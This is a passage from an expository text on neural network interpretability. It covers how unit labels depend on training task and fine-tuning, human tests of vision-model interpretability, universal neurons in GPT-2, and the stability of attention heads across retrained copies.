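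The comparison of training tasks is better controlled, because nearly all the networks used the AlexNet design. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on single objects, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. Zhou and colleagues also examined a dozen self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey pictures understandably had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

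Labels can also change when training continues. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an object-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When they fine-tuned a scene-trained AlexNet on objects, 135 units kept their concept. An analyst who fine-tunes a labelled network can therefore expect to lose nearly half of the labels, even though the architecture stays the same.

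### Whether larger vision models are easier to interpret

Larger models might have more readable units because they have room to give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

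Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, were slightly harder. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million didn't help. The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme pictures for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply.

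In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the test. Participants could sometimes rule out the wrong picture because it resembled the weakly activating examples. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

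In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves ResNet-50 with a gain of 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 26, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline. If we divide each gain by the largest possible gain, both models come out at about 57%, so it is safer to conclude that the test doesn't show a difference between them.

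Colin and colleagues then used a different test to compare six vision transformers. People clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new picture. Chance performance is 50 and a perfect score is 100. A transformer trained on labelled pictures scored 86. Four models of the same size trained without class labels scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. The scores had no significant correlation with the models' accuracy, but a comparison of only six models could easily miss a moderate relationship. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to interpret.

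This agrees with the finding that self-supervised AlexNets had few object detectors. However, the test may favour models trained on labels, because Colin and colleagues chose features for their importance in classifying labelled pictures. They also studied entries of sparse autoencoders, so their results don't show how readable a vision transformer's own neurons are.

### Units that recur across training runs

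If a unit's concept reflects the task rather than chance, a second network trained from different random starting weights should have a similar unit. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such pairs in five copies of GPT-2 trained this way. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found its most correlated neuron in each of the other copies. From each of these correlations they subtracted a baseline, which was the highest correlation they found after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average correlation of 0.75 and an average baseline of 0.20 would qualify.

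In GPT-2 small, 4.2% of neurons were universal, meaning that they activated on the same inputs across models trained from different random seeds. The share was 1.3% in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304 neurons) and Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

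The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many were active on one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to medical text or to places in Canada. Most were rarely active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Searching for recurring neurons can therefore find good candidates for a label without a list of concepts.

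The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that late in training, 5.7% of neurons in GPT-2 small were universal with a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, although the others were about 17 times as numerous. The first layer contributed disproportionately to this effect, so the result doesn't show that a typical universal neuron in a later layer is especially important.

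*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for attention heads. The researchers trained 26 small architectures up to 50 times each and compared every head's attention weights with those of the most similar head in the same layer of another trained copy. In one eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in a middle layer. Heads matched less closely on longer prompts and more closely when training penalised large parameter values.

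Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity. Bali and colleagues didn't subtract a random baseline, as Gurnee and colleagues did, so their similarity of 0.70 doesn't show that heads recur more reliably than neurons. Bali and colleagues also found that in deeper layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more than others in the same layer, so an analyst who labels only the recurring heads could miss some of the most important ones.

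### What to expect in a new network

A method that works on one network is worth trying on a retrained copy. Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in AlexNets trained from different starting weights, and the Sokoban agent's planning channels reappeared in retrained versions. But the analyst has to label each copy from scratch, because unit 15 in one copy has no particular connection to unit 15 in another. In language models, most neurons have no close match anywhere in a retrained copy.

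If a different architecture applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, it is reasonable to expect that some of its units will have clear labels, but not that the share will be the same. Network Dissection's labels, for instance, fitted units in a vision transformer much worse than units in a ResNet-50. A method's success with filters or neurons is little reason to expect it to work on entries of a token's vector or on whole attention heads.

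Repeating the random-direction control in each network is more informative than comparing published scores. Suppose a method gives good labels to 40% of the units in both an old and a new network, but also to 10% of random directions in the old one and 35% in the new one. The units' scores are equal, but in the new network they are hardly any evidence that single units are easier to label than random directions.
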